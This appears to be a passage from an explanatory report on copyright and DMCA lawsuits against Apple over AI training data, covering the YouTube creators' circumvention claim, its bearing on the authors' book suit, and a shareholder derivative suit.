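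As with OpenELM, the creators started from a paper Apple's researchers had published. It listed Panda-70M, a dataset made from millions of YouTube videos, as training data for a text-to-video model. The creators found 508 of their own videos in the dataset.

Apple asked the court on 28 July to dismiss the case. Apple (2026) argued that YouTube's measures are like a glass box around a painting in a museum, which may stop visitors from photocopying the painting but doesn't control access, because everyone can see it. The DMCA bans selling tools that defeat copying controls, but not the act of getting round them. If YouTube's measures control only copying, Apple did nothing the statute forbids.

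The creators replied by citing *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017) in Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the law by decrypting DVDs to obtain the files, even though it had bought the discs and could lawfully watch them on an ordinary player.

On 9 October, Judge Richard Seeborg let the creators' suit against Apple over alleged YouTube scraping go ahead (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). According to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*, he reasoned that YouTube's measures restrict access to its platform and streaming system, so reaching a video by another route can amount to bypassing them. Judges had already allowed similar suits against Snap and ByteDance. Seeborg hasn't decided whether Apple did what the creators allege.

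The outcome should have little direct effect on the authors. The Ninth Circuit treats bypassing a digital lock as a separate violation from copyright infringement, so Apple could win on fair use for the books and still lose the claims over YouTube videos. The authors would also struggle to add a claim like the creators', because the books in Books3 and LibGen were already unlocked when Apple allegedly downloaded them, and printed books have no digital lock to bypass.

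The creators have an advantage over the authors because their DMCA claims don't require registered copyrights. Most YouTube videos are unregistered, so a class limited to registered copyrights would leave out most of their owners. Damages under the DMCA run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each download counts as one act, a million videos would cost Apple at least $200 million.

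Rohit Nath represents both the creators and the authors. Confidentiality orders normally stop a lawyer from using documents from one case in another, but he will know what kinds of records to request. When he asks to stay on as co-lead, he will also have to convince Gonzalez Rogers that he has enough time for her case.

### The shareholder suit

In August 2026 an Apple shareholder sued the company's executives and directors in a California federal court. The shareholder claims they knowingly used copyrighted material to develop Apple's AI services and knew this could lead to lawsuits (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). No decision in the suit has been reported.

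This is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Any damages would go to Apple, not to authors. The shareholder has to show that Apple's leaders failed in their duties to the company, which is harder than showing that Apple infringed a copyright. Shareholders must also usually ask the board to sue first, or explain why asking would be pointless.

The shareholder's suit depends more on the authors' suit than the reverse. If a court finds that Apple's copying was fair use, the shareholder's claim that Apple's leaders pursued an unlawful strategy would be much weaker. For this reason, judges often pause derivative suits until the underlying case is over.

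The shareholder's suit could still help the authors if it goes ahead, because the shareholder would want records of what senior executives and directors knew about the source of the training data. Board papers that warned of pirated books would be strong evidence of wilfulness. The shareholder's accusation alone adds nothing to the authors' evidence, since it could have been taken from the authors' own public complaints.
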